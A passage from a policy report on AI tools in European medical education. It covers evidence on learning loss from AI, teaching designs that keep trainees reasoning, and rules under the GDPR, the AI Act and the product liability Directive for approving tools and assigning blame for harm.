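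Supervised use on placements may help too, though the evidence is weaker. Ong and colleagues describe a study by Xin and colleagues that followed 372 senior students for 12 months while they used diagnostic AI under experienced doctors. Students who engaged more with the AI later reported higher AI literacy, and those with higher AI literacy reported more critical thinking. However, the students rated themselves, and keen students may score well on everything. In a report mentioned by JMIR, a digital health journal, radiology trainees' error rates fell after they examined X-rays with AI. Laurah Turner of the University of Cincinnati told the journal that this result cannot be compared fairly with the colonoscopy results, because the populations, designs and specialties differ.

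A trial from outside medicine separates performance with AI from performance without it more clearly. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, who published it in 2025, studied nearly a thousand pupils practising maths at a Turkish secondary school. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version with teachers' hints built in and instructions not to reveal the answer, and the rest had only their books and notes. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the book group, and those with the hint version scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the book group, while those who had used the hint version scored about the same as the book group.

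| Learners and tool | While they had the AI | Later, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students, rheumatology cases, ChatGPT | 77.5% correct, against 32.4% without AI | No later test |
| Medical students, pathology cases, course chatbot | Better preparation and discussion | No significant gain in knowledge |
| Inexperienced Norwegian doctors, colonoscopy, AI that marks polyps | Found polyps in 39.5% of examinations, against 31.9% before | No significant change from before |
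| Turkish pupils, maths, ordinary chatbot | Marks 48% higher than with books | Marks 17% lower than with books |
| Turkish pupils, maths, chatbot that gave hints | Marks 127% higher than with books | About the same as with books |

School maths differs from medicine, and medical students may be more motivated than teenagers. But the trial shows that learners' performance with a tool can be a very poor guide to what they retain afterwards. A medical school that judges an AI tutor by students' results while they use it could choose the wrong product.

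### Would losing the skill matter?

Some skills may be safe to lose. Doctors used to tap a patient's chest to estimate the size of the heart, but ultrasound is now far better for this. Ong and colleagues recall the fear in the 1960s that calculators would ruin pupils' maths, which proved unfounded because schools protected the basic skills and taught more advanced reasoning. Some educators want medicine to adapt similarly. At the Association of American Medical Colleges' November 2026 meeting, two educators and an AI expert urged schools to focus on physicians' human skills, according to AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* (2026).

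This reply holds only if the tool is available whenever the doctor needs it, including during a cyberattack or after she moves to a hospital that has not bought it. She must also be able to notice its mistakes without the skill she has given up. A broken ultrasound machine usually produces no picture or an obviously bad one, but a wrong diagnosis from an LLM reads just like a right one. Ong and colleagues call the calculator comparison imperfect because AI is taking on judgement, interpretation and communication, which are central to a doctor's expertise.

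Others argue that AI feedback speeds up learning. A trainee whose supervisor has no time to discuss her case may learn more from a chatbot than she would with no feedback. For this to work, the feedback must be mostly correct, come after she has made her own attempt, and produce gains that last once the tool is gone. The virtual-patient trials support a short-term benefit from feedback. Xie and colleagues' work on an anaesthesia teaching assistant does as well, but they too call for research on long-term learning.

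The most radical reply is that doctors should defer to models, which already outperform them on some tasks. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 doctors to solve written cases with or without GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors would have done better if they had copied GPT-4's answers, and current models are much stronger.

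Written cases overstate a model's diagnostic ability because someone has already picked out the relevant facts. On a ward, a person has to notice that the patient's leg is swollen and ask about her recent flight before any model can use that information. A trainee who has never learned to reason about a blood clot may not look at the leg. The argument for deferring to AI therefore holds only if the AI is better with real patients, including when the person gathering the information is a poor diagnostician.

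Relying on AI also raises the question of who catches its remaining errors. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100. A doctor who checks its answers may correct some of the ten errors, but she may also reject some correct answers. If she wrongly rejects 5% of the correct answers, she introduces 4.5 errors and has to correct 45% of the AI's errors just to do as well as a doctor who always accepts its answers. If the AI is right in 95 cases, she introduces 4.75 errors and has to correct 95% of the AI's errors. If it is right in 98 cases, her checking does more harm than good even if she corrects both of the AI's errors.

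The more accurate an AI model is, the more skilled a doctor must be for her checking to help. This is a good argument for deferring to a very accurate model, but it doesn't justify training doctors who can't reason and then making them the safeguard, a role that the AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems would give them. If hospitals rely on doctors to catch errors, the doctors need more skill than they did before, particularly at recognising when to leave a correct answer alone.

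### Teaching that might prevent the harm

The simplest design is for trainees to reason before they consult AI. The trainee with the breathless patient would write down three possible diagnoses, with the findings for and against each, before opening the chatbot. This gives her the practice defended in the BMJ article and a record to compare with the AI's answer.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) report an exercise with 185 second-year students. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26, and the weakest students gained most. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change, which suggests that they could not reliably tell good influence from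 bad. Reasoning first did not prevent AI from making some students less accurate, and without a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, the exercise cannot show whether it reduced the number. Hayden and colleagues recommend that teachers discuss the case with students afterwards.

Abdulnour and colleagues propose a structure for that discussion, called DEFT-AI. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about AI use. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI* turns it into questions that a supervisor can ask on a ward round. In the case of the breathless patient, the conversation might go through these steps:

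- *Diagnosis*: What did you think was wrong before you asked the AI, and what exactly did you ask it?
- *Evidence*: Which findings fit pneumonia, and which do not? Did you open the sources that the AI cited?
- *Feedback*: Where did you and the AI disagree, and who turned out to be right?
- *Teaching*: What should make you think of a clot in the lung, and why might the AI have missed it?
- *AI recommendation*: For which parts of a case like this should you use AI next time?

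The second question under "Evidence" also guards against mis-skilling, because it exposes a false source before the trainee learns from it. The supervisor can look at the prompts on the trainee's own screen. Collecting them is unnecessary and would create another store of personal data about the trainee and perhaps the patient.

No trial seems to have compared DEFT-AI with ordinary supervision yet. The main drawback of DEFT-AI is the time it takes. A supervisor who discusses two cases a day with each of four trainees, at five minutes per case, needs 40 minutes a day. A hospital that wants the benefit has to include that time in her timetable.

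Abdulnour and colleagues also distinguish two ways of working with AI, according to Díaz García's summary, *Diego Díaz García Highlights NEJM Paper on AI in Clinical Education*. A "centaur" divides the work with the AI, for example by making the diagnosis herself and having the AI draft the letter, while a "cyborg" works with the AI throughout each task. Abdulnour and colleagues want doctors to be able to switch between the two. Beginners should probably start as centaurs, because a supervisor can then see which part of the work they did.

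Another design has the tool give hints instead of answers. The Turkish trial is the best evidence that this can prevent harm, though pupils given hints did no better than those using books. At Johns Hopkins University in the United States, students work through AI-generated cases and then defend their decisions in a dialogue with the tool, according to the University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *Questions on AI in education* (2026). Schools cannot stop students from quickly getting the answer from another chatbot, so the hints' usefulness depends on students having a reason to make the effort.

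Warning students that ChatGPT can be wrong probably does little on its own. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings did not meaningfully change students' diagnostic behaviour. The students already gave ChatGPT's advice little weight, which may explain the result.

More specific cues may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training solved six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other LLMs. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it is unclear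 which one helped. A traffic light can also fail when the other models make the same error. It may protect patients, but it does not teach trainees to reason and may become another tool they rely on.

#### Assessment without AI

Schools need to test trainees without AI to find out whether any of these designs work, because assessment with AI can hide a missing skill. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, students in a clinical exam wrote patient notes using software that drafts notes from the conversation. Most of the weaker students scored higher on these notes, although some of that may be chance, because people who do badly once tend to do better the next time. Scores for recording the patient's main complaint fell. A school that saw only the assisted notes could not have told which students were able to write one alone. In addition, 10 of 47 students thought the software might make them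 learn less.

Airlines have a similar problem with autopilots, so pilots practise flying by hand and dealing with failures. A medical school could hold some simulated ward sessions without AI every term and set a minimum standard that trainees must meet unaided. It would also need sessions in which the AI gives some wrong advice, because a trainee who diagnoses well alone can still accept wrong advice from a chatbot that sounds confident. Teachers should warn trainees that errors may occur, and correct every planted error straight afterwards so that nobody learns it.

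Unaided exams would also let a school run the missing trial. It could randomly assign half of a year group to a tutor that gives answers and half to one that gives hints, then examine everyone without AI at the end of the year. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 12 points, the school would need about 90 trainees in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 565 in each group, so several schools would have to run the trial together.

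## Who must approve and supervise these tools, and who answers for mistakes?

No single body in the EU approves AI tools for medical training. Several bodies each decide a separate part of the question, and a tool can satisfy all of them without anyone checking whether it teaches well.

| Body | What it decides | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| School | Whether the tool enters the course and counts towards marks | Whether trainees may enter a hospital's patient data |
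| Placement hospital | Which tools trainees may use with its patients and records | How the school teaches or marks |
| Data protection officer | Nothing formally; the officer advises and monitors | Whether to go ahead |
| Research ethics committee | Whether a study may start | What happens in ordinary teaching |
| Supervising clinician | Whether a trainee may use an approved tool for a particular task | Whether the hospital approves the tool |
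| Professional regulator | Standards for doctors and, in some countries, for students | Usually nothing about individual products |
| Vendor | What the tool is for, and when its underlying model changes | Whether the school's use is lawful |

The dean or the hospital's management is responsible for approving a tool, though schools and hospitals often treat the data protection officer's signature as the approval. Under Article 38 of the GDPR, nobody may instruct the officer on what to conclude, and the officer may not take on tasks that conflict with giving independent advice. An officer who also picked the product would be checking their own choice. If the dean or management goes against the officer's advice, they should write down their reasons.

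### One student, three placements

Suppose a medical student spends the autumn at a university hospital, the winter at a district hospital and the spring with a family doctor. The university hospital lets students use the drafting assistant in its record system. The district hospital blocks chatbots on its network, but she can still use them on her phone. The family doctor has never thought about it. Her school's policy, written with essays in mind, lets her use the university's chatbot "for learning". If she keeps using AI at the district hospital as she did at the university hospital, she breaks a rule that nobody has shown her.

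The hospital or practice decides what may happen to its patients' data, and the school decides what may happen in coursework. A student therefore needs permission from both to use an AI tool for a reflective account about a patient. The university hospital's approval applies only while the student is on its premises.

The placement agreement, the contract under which a hospital accepts a school's students, is the obvious place to settle these questions. It could name the approved tools, the person who answers questions about them, and the person a student calls after a mistake. But a school with forty placement sites can't negotiate a separate AI policy with each, and many family practices have no lawyer. A default rule would cover the gaps by barring patient information from any tool that the site has not approved in writing. However, where a site approves no tools, students would still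 be tempted to use them with patient information and would have no lawful way to do so.

### When does teaching become research?

Research ethics committees protect people who take part in studies. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki calls for a committee's approval before medical research on people, or on their identifiable data, begins. Countries differ on where teaching ends and research begins, but the distinction usually depends on whether the project aims to produce knowledge for people outside the school and whether it does something to trainees that a normal course would not, such as assigning them to groups at random.

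| Project | Research? | Who should look at it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole year uses a virtual patient, and a survey helps the school decide whether to renew the licence | Usually not | The school, with a DPIA if the risks are high |
| Half the year gets a tutor that gives hints and half gets one that gives answers, and the school publishes the exam results | Yes | The ethics committee, before anyone is assigned |
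| A teacher decides in June to publish a survey from January | Unclear, and perhaps too late for approval | The ethics committee should have seen the plan in December |
| The supplier wants transcripts to improve its product | Not the school's research | The school's management, because this is a new purpose that needs its own legal ground |

Forty volunteers who test a tool in a trial get review by an independent committee, an information sheet and the right to leave, but 1,200 trainees may get none of these protections if their school makes the same tool compulsory.

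A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) provides some oversight, but it does not require anyone to ask whether the tool improves history-taking, or how a dying virtual patient might affect a trainee whose father has just died. Oversight also gets little attention in the academic literature. Of the 82 articles that Itani and colleagues reviewed, 40% discussed responsibility, 30% accountability and only 12% surveillance.

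Teachers choose textbooks and hire actors without asking a committee, and ethics committees already have long queues, so teachers can fairly object to committee review of a tool that drafts quiz questions. Some AI tools, unlike textbooks, record the student. A sensible compromise is a small review group for tools that record trainees, mark them or take in patient data. It could consist of the course leader, a clinician, a student and someone from another department, with the data protection officer as adviser. The group needs the power to refuse a tool, because otherwise it will mostly improve the paperwork for decisions that others have already made.

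When a project is research, trainees' agreement must be freely given. Those who decline must get equivalent teaching, and the person who invites trainees to take part should not also grade them.

### Taking one tool through approval

A school wants an LLM virtual patient that listens and speaks for the 200 trainees in the earlier example. Each trainee would hold thirty conversations with it over a 40-week year.

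#### The purpose

The school starts by writing down what the tool is for, narrowly enough to rule out other uses. For example, it might write, "Third-year trainees practise taking a history. The tool comments on the words they used. Only the trainee sees the comments." This rules out using the tool for final marks, which would probably make it high-risk under the AI Act, and for inferring emotion from the voice. If a colleague later asks for the scores, the school can point to this statement.

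The school should also collect trainees' voices only if the purpose of the exercise requires speech. Typing is enough if trainees only need to learn which questions to ask. Trainees who need to practise saying difficult things aloud have a reason to speak, but the school has no reason to keep the audio once the software has turned it into text.

#### The data protection impact assessment

Under guidance endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, a use of personal data that meets two of nine criteria usually needs a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR. This tool meets at least three: it evaluates people, those people depend on the school, and the technology is new.

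The school, not the supplier, carries out the assessment, though it will need the supplier's documents. It must ask its data protection officer for advice and, where appropriate, trainees or their representatives for their views. In the assessment, the school must describe the use and its purposes, judge whether that use is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the measures against those risks.

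A school's description of the tool should follow one spoken sentence from start to finish. The trainee's browser sends her voice to the supplier. Speech-recognition software turns it into text, an LLM writes the simulated patient's reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. The supplier may rent each of these programs from a different company, so four companies could handle a single conversation. Describing the tool only as "hosted by the supplier" would leave out the other three.

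The risks and measures might look like this:

| Risk | Measure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A trainee tells a real patient's story to the virtual one | A reminder on the start screen and a button that deletes the conversation | Some trainees will forget |
| A tutor reads practice transcripts and marks the trainee down later | Software permissions that keep tutors out, not just a promise | Administrators could still open them |
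| The software mishears a trainee with a strong accent and criticises her for a question she did ask | Tests with several accents, and a typed version | Occasional wrong feedback, which she can check against the transcript |
| Someone steals the recordings | Deletion of the sound after transcription and of the text after 28 days | Four weeks of transcripts |
| A case upsets a trainee | A warning before distressing cases and a named person to contact | Some distress, as with actors |

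Deleting transcripts regularly limits how many a thief can take. The trainees will hold 6,000 conversations in the year, or 150 a week. If the school keeps every transcript, a thief in the last week gets all 6,000. If it deletes each one after four weeks, the thief gets about 600.

If the measures cannot reduce a high risk, the school must consult the national data protection authority before it starts. The authority has up to eight weeks to give written advice and can add six more. To allow for all 14 weeks before a course that begins on 1 October, the school would have to send the file by 25 June.

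#### The processor contract

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a written contract with the supplier. It must bind the supplier to use the data only on the school's documented instructions, keep them secure and confidential, help the school to answer trainees' requests, accept audits, and delete or return everything at the end. For an AI tool, the wording of a few clauses matters more than the rest:

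- Training: the supplier may not use recordings, transcripts or anything derived from them to train or improve a model, and must bind its own suppliers to the same rule. Schools should look for an exception for "anonymised" data. Voices and personal stories are hard to anonymise, and a supplier that uses them for its own ends becomes a controller for that use.
- Retention: the time limit should cover backups and any logs that the supplier keeps to detect abuse. A 28-day limit in the app means little if another company stores the text for a year.
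- Location: the contract should say where the data are stored and also from where staff can open them.
- Changes: the supplier must announce new subcontractors in time for the school to object. The GDPR does not require notice of a new underlying model, so the school has to ask for it, because its earlier tests no longer count once the model changes.

The Global Campus of Human Rights also advises universities to get contractual assurances about the accuracy of the data that went into a system. Few suppliers that rent someone else's LLM will be able to offer much assurance.

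A single school has little power to change a large company's standard terms, but schools have more when they act together. In December 2024 SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and university hospitals, published a data protection impact assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot that found four high risks, and advised its members not to use the product for now. Microsoft then made changes, and in September 2025 SURF lowered its rating of the remaining risks to medium and advised caution instead. This is good evidence that an assessment can lead a company to change its product, provided the assessors are willing to recommend against buying it.

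#### The pilot

Suppose twenty volunteers each hold three conversations with a virtual patient and let a teacher read the transcripts. The school decides beforehand what would make it stop the test, such as the virtual patient breaking character and giving dangerous medical advice.

If none of the 60 conversations contains such an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, or 300 of the year's 6,000 conversations. This estimate uses a statistical rule of thumb that after n trials without an event, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n. To lower that limit to 1%, the school would need 300 error-free conversations, or fifteen per volunteer.

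Labelling a pilot as research does not take it outside the AI Act. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. But Hoeren (2025), in *Rechtsgutachten zur Bedeutung der europäischen KI-Verordnung für Hochschulen*, a legal opinion for German universities, reads this exemption narrowly, so that it does not apply if the school plans to use the tool in teaching later or even thinks it possible. Work on the tool before anyone uses it stays exempt, but tests under real conditions do not.

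Hoeren also looks at schools that build such a tool themselves. A school that makes a bare model usable by adding parts such as an interface and filters becomes the provider of the finished system. If it only adds something to a product that already works, whether it becomes the provider depends on the case. The more the school changes, the more likely it is to have a provider's duties.

#### Information, complaints and an end date

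The notice to trainees can be short: "You will be talking to an AI that plays a patient. It turns your voice into text and deletes the recording. You can read the text for 28 days. Your teachers cannot read it, and it does not affect your marks. Please do not mention real patients. If you would rather practise with an actor, tell us." An accompanying full notice gives the remaining information required by Article 13 of the GDPR and explains what happens if a trainee says that someone is in danger.

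Complaints should go to someone who has the authority to switch the tool off and is not one of the trainee's examiners. If a virtual patient makes a racist remark, for example, the trainee should be able to have the case withdrawn the same day without finding out which committee bought it. Trainees can send requests to access or delete their data to the data protection officer, and can always complain to the national data protection authority.

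Finally, the approval should expire after a set period, such as twelve months, and the school should stop using the tool unless it renews the approval. The GDPR requires a review of the DPIA where the risk changes, so a new model, a new purpose or a serious complaint should bring the expiry date forward. The school also has to keep enough actors available to teach without the tool, or nobody will believe that it would withdraw it.

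### Do policies change what trainees do?

No published study seems to have compared what trainees enter into chatbots before and after a policy was introduced. Many schools have written rules, but these often concern coursework, as the French deans' charter does. A student can know them well and still not know what the ward allows.

The limited evidence does not favour relying on rules alone. The Dutch family practice whose employee put patients' data into a chatbot had a rule against it, and nine in ten trainees in the American survey did not know their school's policy. Similarly, in a study of a related problem, Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of an American hospital group over eight months. The failure rate was only 1.7% lower among trained staff than among untrained staff, and having recently completed the compulsory annual course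 made no significant difference.

Providing a safe tool may work better than forbidding unsafe ones. The shared computing centre of the University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society runs a service called Chat AI, which Ali Doosthosseini and colleagues described in 2024. It offers open models on the centre's own computers and does not store conversations with them on its servers. This removes several choices a trainee could get wrong. Nobody seems to have measured whether it also draws trainees away from their private accounts.

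A school could cheaply test whether a new policy stops students from entering patient details into AI tools by running anonymous surveys before and after it takes effect. In Grenoble, 18.1% of students who used AI on placement knew they had entered a patient's name, ID or address. If a policy halved that rate, a school or group of schools would need answers from about 220 students who use AI on placement in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

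### The duty to support AI literacy

Article 4 is the only rule in the AI Act that deals directly with training the people who use these tools. From February 2025 it required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026 they have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The measures must take account of people's knowledge and experience, the setting, and the people on whom the organisation uses the AI, which on a ward means the patients.

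The European Union explains in the amendment's recitals that the old duty was unsuitable for some organisations and burdened smaller companies most. That is a weak reason to relax it for a university hospital with thousands of staff. But the old duty may not have achieved much. In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of AI training did not stop doctors from following ChatGPT's planted errors, and most hospitals will offer far less.

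#### Does it cover students?

Article 4 covers an organisation's staff and "other persons" who operate or use AI systems on its behalf. A qualified doctor in specialist training is on the hospital's staff, but it is less clear whether students fall into either group. In its answers to common questions, which Spain's AI supervisory agency AESIA reproduces, the Commission describes these other persons as people broadly within the organisation's remit, such as contractors and clients.

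Hoeren's opinion depends on how he reads the words "on their behalf" in Article 4. He concludes that the article applies when a school tells students to use an AI tool for an assignment, because they then use it on the school's behalf, but not when the school merely gives them access to a chatbot. He rejects a possible wider reading of the English phrase, which would include anything done in the school's interest. He argues that the school gains nothing from students' voluntary use and that the duty might discourage schools from offering access at all. The University of Oldenburg's *AI competence obligation for universities according to Art. 4* likewise includes students whose course requires them to use AI.

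So the school's duty covers a compulsory virtual patient but probably not an optional tutor. Hoeren does not discuss placements, but his reasoning fits them too, because the hospital gains when a student uses its assistant to draft a letter that the ward then sends. It would be sensible to assume that she uses it on the hospital's behalf and that the hospital has to support her training. Knecht's *Anwendung der KI-Verordnung auf die Duale Hochschule Baden-Württemberg* treats the legal position of students who divide their time between a university and an employer as unresolved, and medical students on placement are in much the same situation.

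#### What counts as a measure

Hoeren argued that schools had to make staff training compulsory because optional training does not "ensure" anything. The July amendment removed the word "ensure", on which that argument rests. Much of his other advice still seems sound. A short course can be enough, an outside course is acceptable, teachers can deliver the training in their own classes, and the school should keep a record of what it did. The school can delegate the work to its lecturers but remains responsible for it.

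Enforcement of Article 4 of the AI Act is light. National market surveillance authorities supervise compliance, according to the European Commission's *AI talent skills and literacy*, but Oldenburg notes that the Act lists no fine for a breach. A breach may matter more in court. If a trainee harms a patient with a tool that the hospital gave her, the patient's lawyer will ask what training she had received on it.

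Trainees would learn more from finding a wrong dose in a confidently worded AI answer than from an hour on how neural networks work. It would also help to show them which tool their hospital allows and whom to call after pasting something into the wrong one.

### What professional guidance adds

The World Health Organization (WHO) guidance on AI models that handle text, images and other kinds of data, published in January 2024, often comes up when schools write their policies. It lists medical and nursing education among the five main uses of these models in health, but is written mostly for governments and companies. Its recommendations include that governments require independent audits and impact assessments after release when such models are used on a large scale. A school can't impose these requirements alone, but it can refuse to buy from suppliers that have never let an outsider test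 their product.

In 2023 the Association for Medical Education in Europe (AMEE) published a guide by Ken Masters for teachers and administrators. It treats data collection, anonymity, consent, ownership, bias, responsibility and other subjects as problems of everyday teaching, which makes it the most useful of the three for a review group. It predates most of the tools that trainees now use, so its coverage of the technology is more dated than the questions it raises.

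The AAMC's *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* is an American framework of the skills learners need, from medical school onwards, to use AI safely, effectively and responsibly. Itani and colleagues describe separate AAMC principles on ethical implementation, inclusive access, collaboration between disciplines and data security. A competency list helps in deciding what to teach and examine, but is less useful for deciding whether to allow a particular tool.

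None of these three documents is binding on European schools, and a school's policy can cite them all without naming who approves a tool. A school would do well to take its questions from AMEE and its learning goals from the AAMC, and to name the person responsible for each decision.

### Who answers when a patient is harmed?

Suppose a newly qualified doctor asks an AI tutor sold for exam revision how much of a blood thinner to give a patient with poor kidney function. The answer is twice the safe dose. She prescribes it, her supervisor agrees without checking, and the patient has a serious bleed.

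The patient will usually claim against the hospital, which in most countries answers for the mistakes of people who work under its direction. The rules depend on national law, and in some countries a public scheme pays without anyone having to prove fault. The hospital may also be at fault itself, for example if it knew that trainees used the tutor on night shifts and did nothing about it.

A supervisor is responsible for what she delegates to a trainee and how closely she checks it. Using a dose suggested by software does not lower the standard of care, since a careful doctor would have checked the dose whatever its source. The supervisor has a stronger defence if the trainee hid where the dose came from.

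The trainee is responsible if she goes beyond her competence, ignores the hospital's rules or conceals what she did. The consequences for her will often be more professional than financial, and will come from her employer, her school or the regulator. Before a placement, students should ask whose insurance covers them, because the school and the hospital may each assume that the other's does. A school that told its students to use the tutor on the ward would share the blame.

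#### The company that made the tool

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes clear that software is a product, including AI systems used over the internet. The manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it was not careless. Until now, patients seeking compensation from a software company have faced doubt about whether software counts as a product.

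The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December. Tools already on sale by then stay under the 1985 directive. Courts will have to decide when an AI tutor from 2025 with a new underlying model counts as a new product.

The company will probably argue first that it supplied information, which is not a product under the Directive. This exclusion covers the content of media files and e-books. In 2021 the Court of Justice took the same view in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt, but the Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

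A chatbot's wrong dose looks a lot like that tip. But the newspaper printed text that somebody had written, whereas the chatbot produced the dose by running, and the recitals mention damage that software causes "through its execution". A dose calculator that showed the wrong number would surely be defective software. The same argument should work against a product built for clinical questions, but it is weaker against a general chatbot, and no court has yet ruled on the point under the new Directive.

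The patient must then show that the tutor was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect. A court considers the labelling and instructions, but also "reasonably foreseeable use". A label that says "for exams only" can keep a tutor outside the Medical Devices Regulation, but it does not decide a compensation claim if the company could foresee that doctors would use the tutor on patients. The company can still argue that one wrong answer does not prove a defect, because everyone knows LLMs make mistakes and it told users to check.

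Patients can prove their claims more easily than before. Once the patient has made the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

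The company cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the trainee and her supervisor should have noticed the mistake, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. It also cannot exclude its liability to the patient in its terms of use. Its defences include that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that countries can restrict this defence, and that Finland will continue to exclude it.

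The company that sells the tutor and the company that made the LLM inside it can both be liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can claim compensation from its importer or its EU representative. Claims normally expire ten years after the product came onto the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

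Hospitals and schools can also count as manufacturers. The Directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and its recitals mention products made for publicly funded services. A university hospital that builds its own diagnostic assistant may therefore be liable for its defects even if the hospital was not at fault. A school that substantially modifies someone else's tool and then supplies it to trainees may be liable in the same way.

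#### Harm that the Directive leaves out

The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. A privacy breach or discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim under it. If the tutor's maker leaks a patient's history, or marking software fails a trainee because of her accent, the patient or trainee needs another legal basis for a claim.

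Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss when their personal data is mishandled, but they must show actual damage, not just a broken rule. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. In 2024 it held that a controller cannot avoid liability simply by blaming someone who acted under its authority. So if a student pastes a named patient's record into her own AI account during a ward task, showing that she ignored hospital policy will not be a sufficient defence for the hospital.

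| Harm | Who is likely to answer | On what basis |
|---|---|---|
| Injury from a wrong dose that staff accepted | The hospital, and sometimes the supervisor or trainee | National rules on medical negligence |
| The same injury, where the software was defective | The maker of the tool or of the model inside it | Product liability, without fault |
| Injury from an assistant that the hospital built | The hospital | Negligence, and possibly product liability |
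| A leaked record | The hospital, and the company if it broke its own duties | Article 82 of the GDPR |
| An unfair mark | The school | Exam appeals, discrimination law and the GDPR |

#### A law that is not ready everywhere

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many will be late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished and five with no known public progress. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A directive does not normally create duties for private companies until a country adopts it, so patients in a country that is late may have to rely on the old law for a while, even against a tool that went on sale after the deadline.

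Claims based on fault have had no comparable reform. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault when an AI system was involved, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI product. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the Parliament are divided over bringing such rules back.

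For now, the patient with the bleed gets help proving a claim against the tutor's maker, but for a claim against the hospital she must rely on national rules. For either claim, she needs to know what the tutor answered. The hospital should be able to find the question and the reply if the trainee used a tool it provides, but if the trainee used her own phone, the only copy may be in an account she can delete.

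## How do the rules differ between European countries?

National laws besides negligence law also matter to a trainee who uses a chatbot. Each country sets its own penalty for breaking professional secrecy, decides which companies may store hospital records, and chooses who can discipline a student or a doctor.

EU law deliberately lets countries set some of their own rules. Article 9(4) of the GDPR allows member states to add conditions and limits on the use of health data. Under the EU treaties, countries organise their own health services, and the EU may support their education systems but not harmonise their education laws. An EU directive requires basic medical training to last at least five years and 5,500 hours so that countries can recognise each other's degrees, but each country decides what a student may do on a ward. The AI Act allows less variation because most of its duties are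 the same across the EU.

Suppose a final-year student from Lisbon is on an exchange placement abroad. Her university has licensed a chatbot whose supplier stores chats in the EU and does not train models on them. A doctor asks her to draft the discharge letter for a 68-year-old man recovering from pneumonia, and she wants to paste his notes into the chatbot.

The university's licence is not enough in any of the five countries below. The notes come from the hospital's records, so the hospital has to approve the tool and have its own contract with the supplier. A doctor must also check the letter and take responsibility for it. If the hospital has not approved a tool, the student can still ask the chatbot for a blank template and fill it in by hand in the hospital's system.

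The host country's criminal law applies to what she types there. But the bodies that discipline doctors normally have power only over registered doctors, so any sanction against her as a student will come from the hospital, which can end the placement, or from her university in Lisbon.

| Country | Secrecy rule and basic maximum penalty | Extra rules for health data | Main supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
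| France | Article 226-13 of the Criminal Code: a year in prison and €15,000 | Certification for companies that host care records | CNIL for data protection; the Haute Autorité de santé certifies hospitals |
| Germany | Section 203 of the Criminal Code: a year in prison or a fine | State hospital laws; a security attestation for cloud services | State and church data protection authorities; medical chambers |
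| Italy | Article 622 of the Criminal Code: a year in prison or a €516 fine, if harm could result | A ban on making health data public; research rules in Law 132/2025 | The Garante for data protection; two national agencies for AI; doctors' orders |
| Netherlands | Article 272 of the Criminal Code: a year in prison or a fine | A compulsory security standard for care providers, NEN 7510 | The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens for data protection; the health inspectorate; disciplinary courts |
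| United Kingdom | A duty of confidence, enforced mostly by civil courts and professional regulators | Conditions in the Data Protection Act 2018 | The Information Commissioner; the General Medical Council; the device regulator, MHRA |

### France: certified hosts

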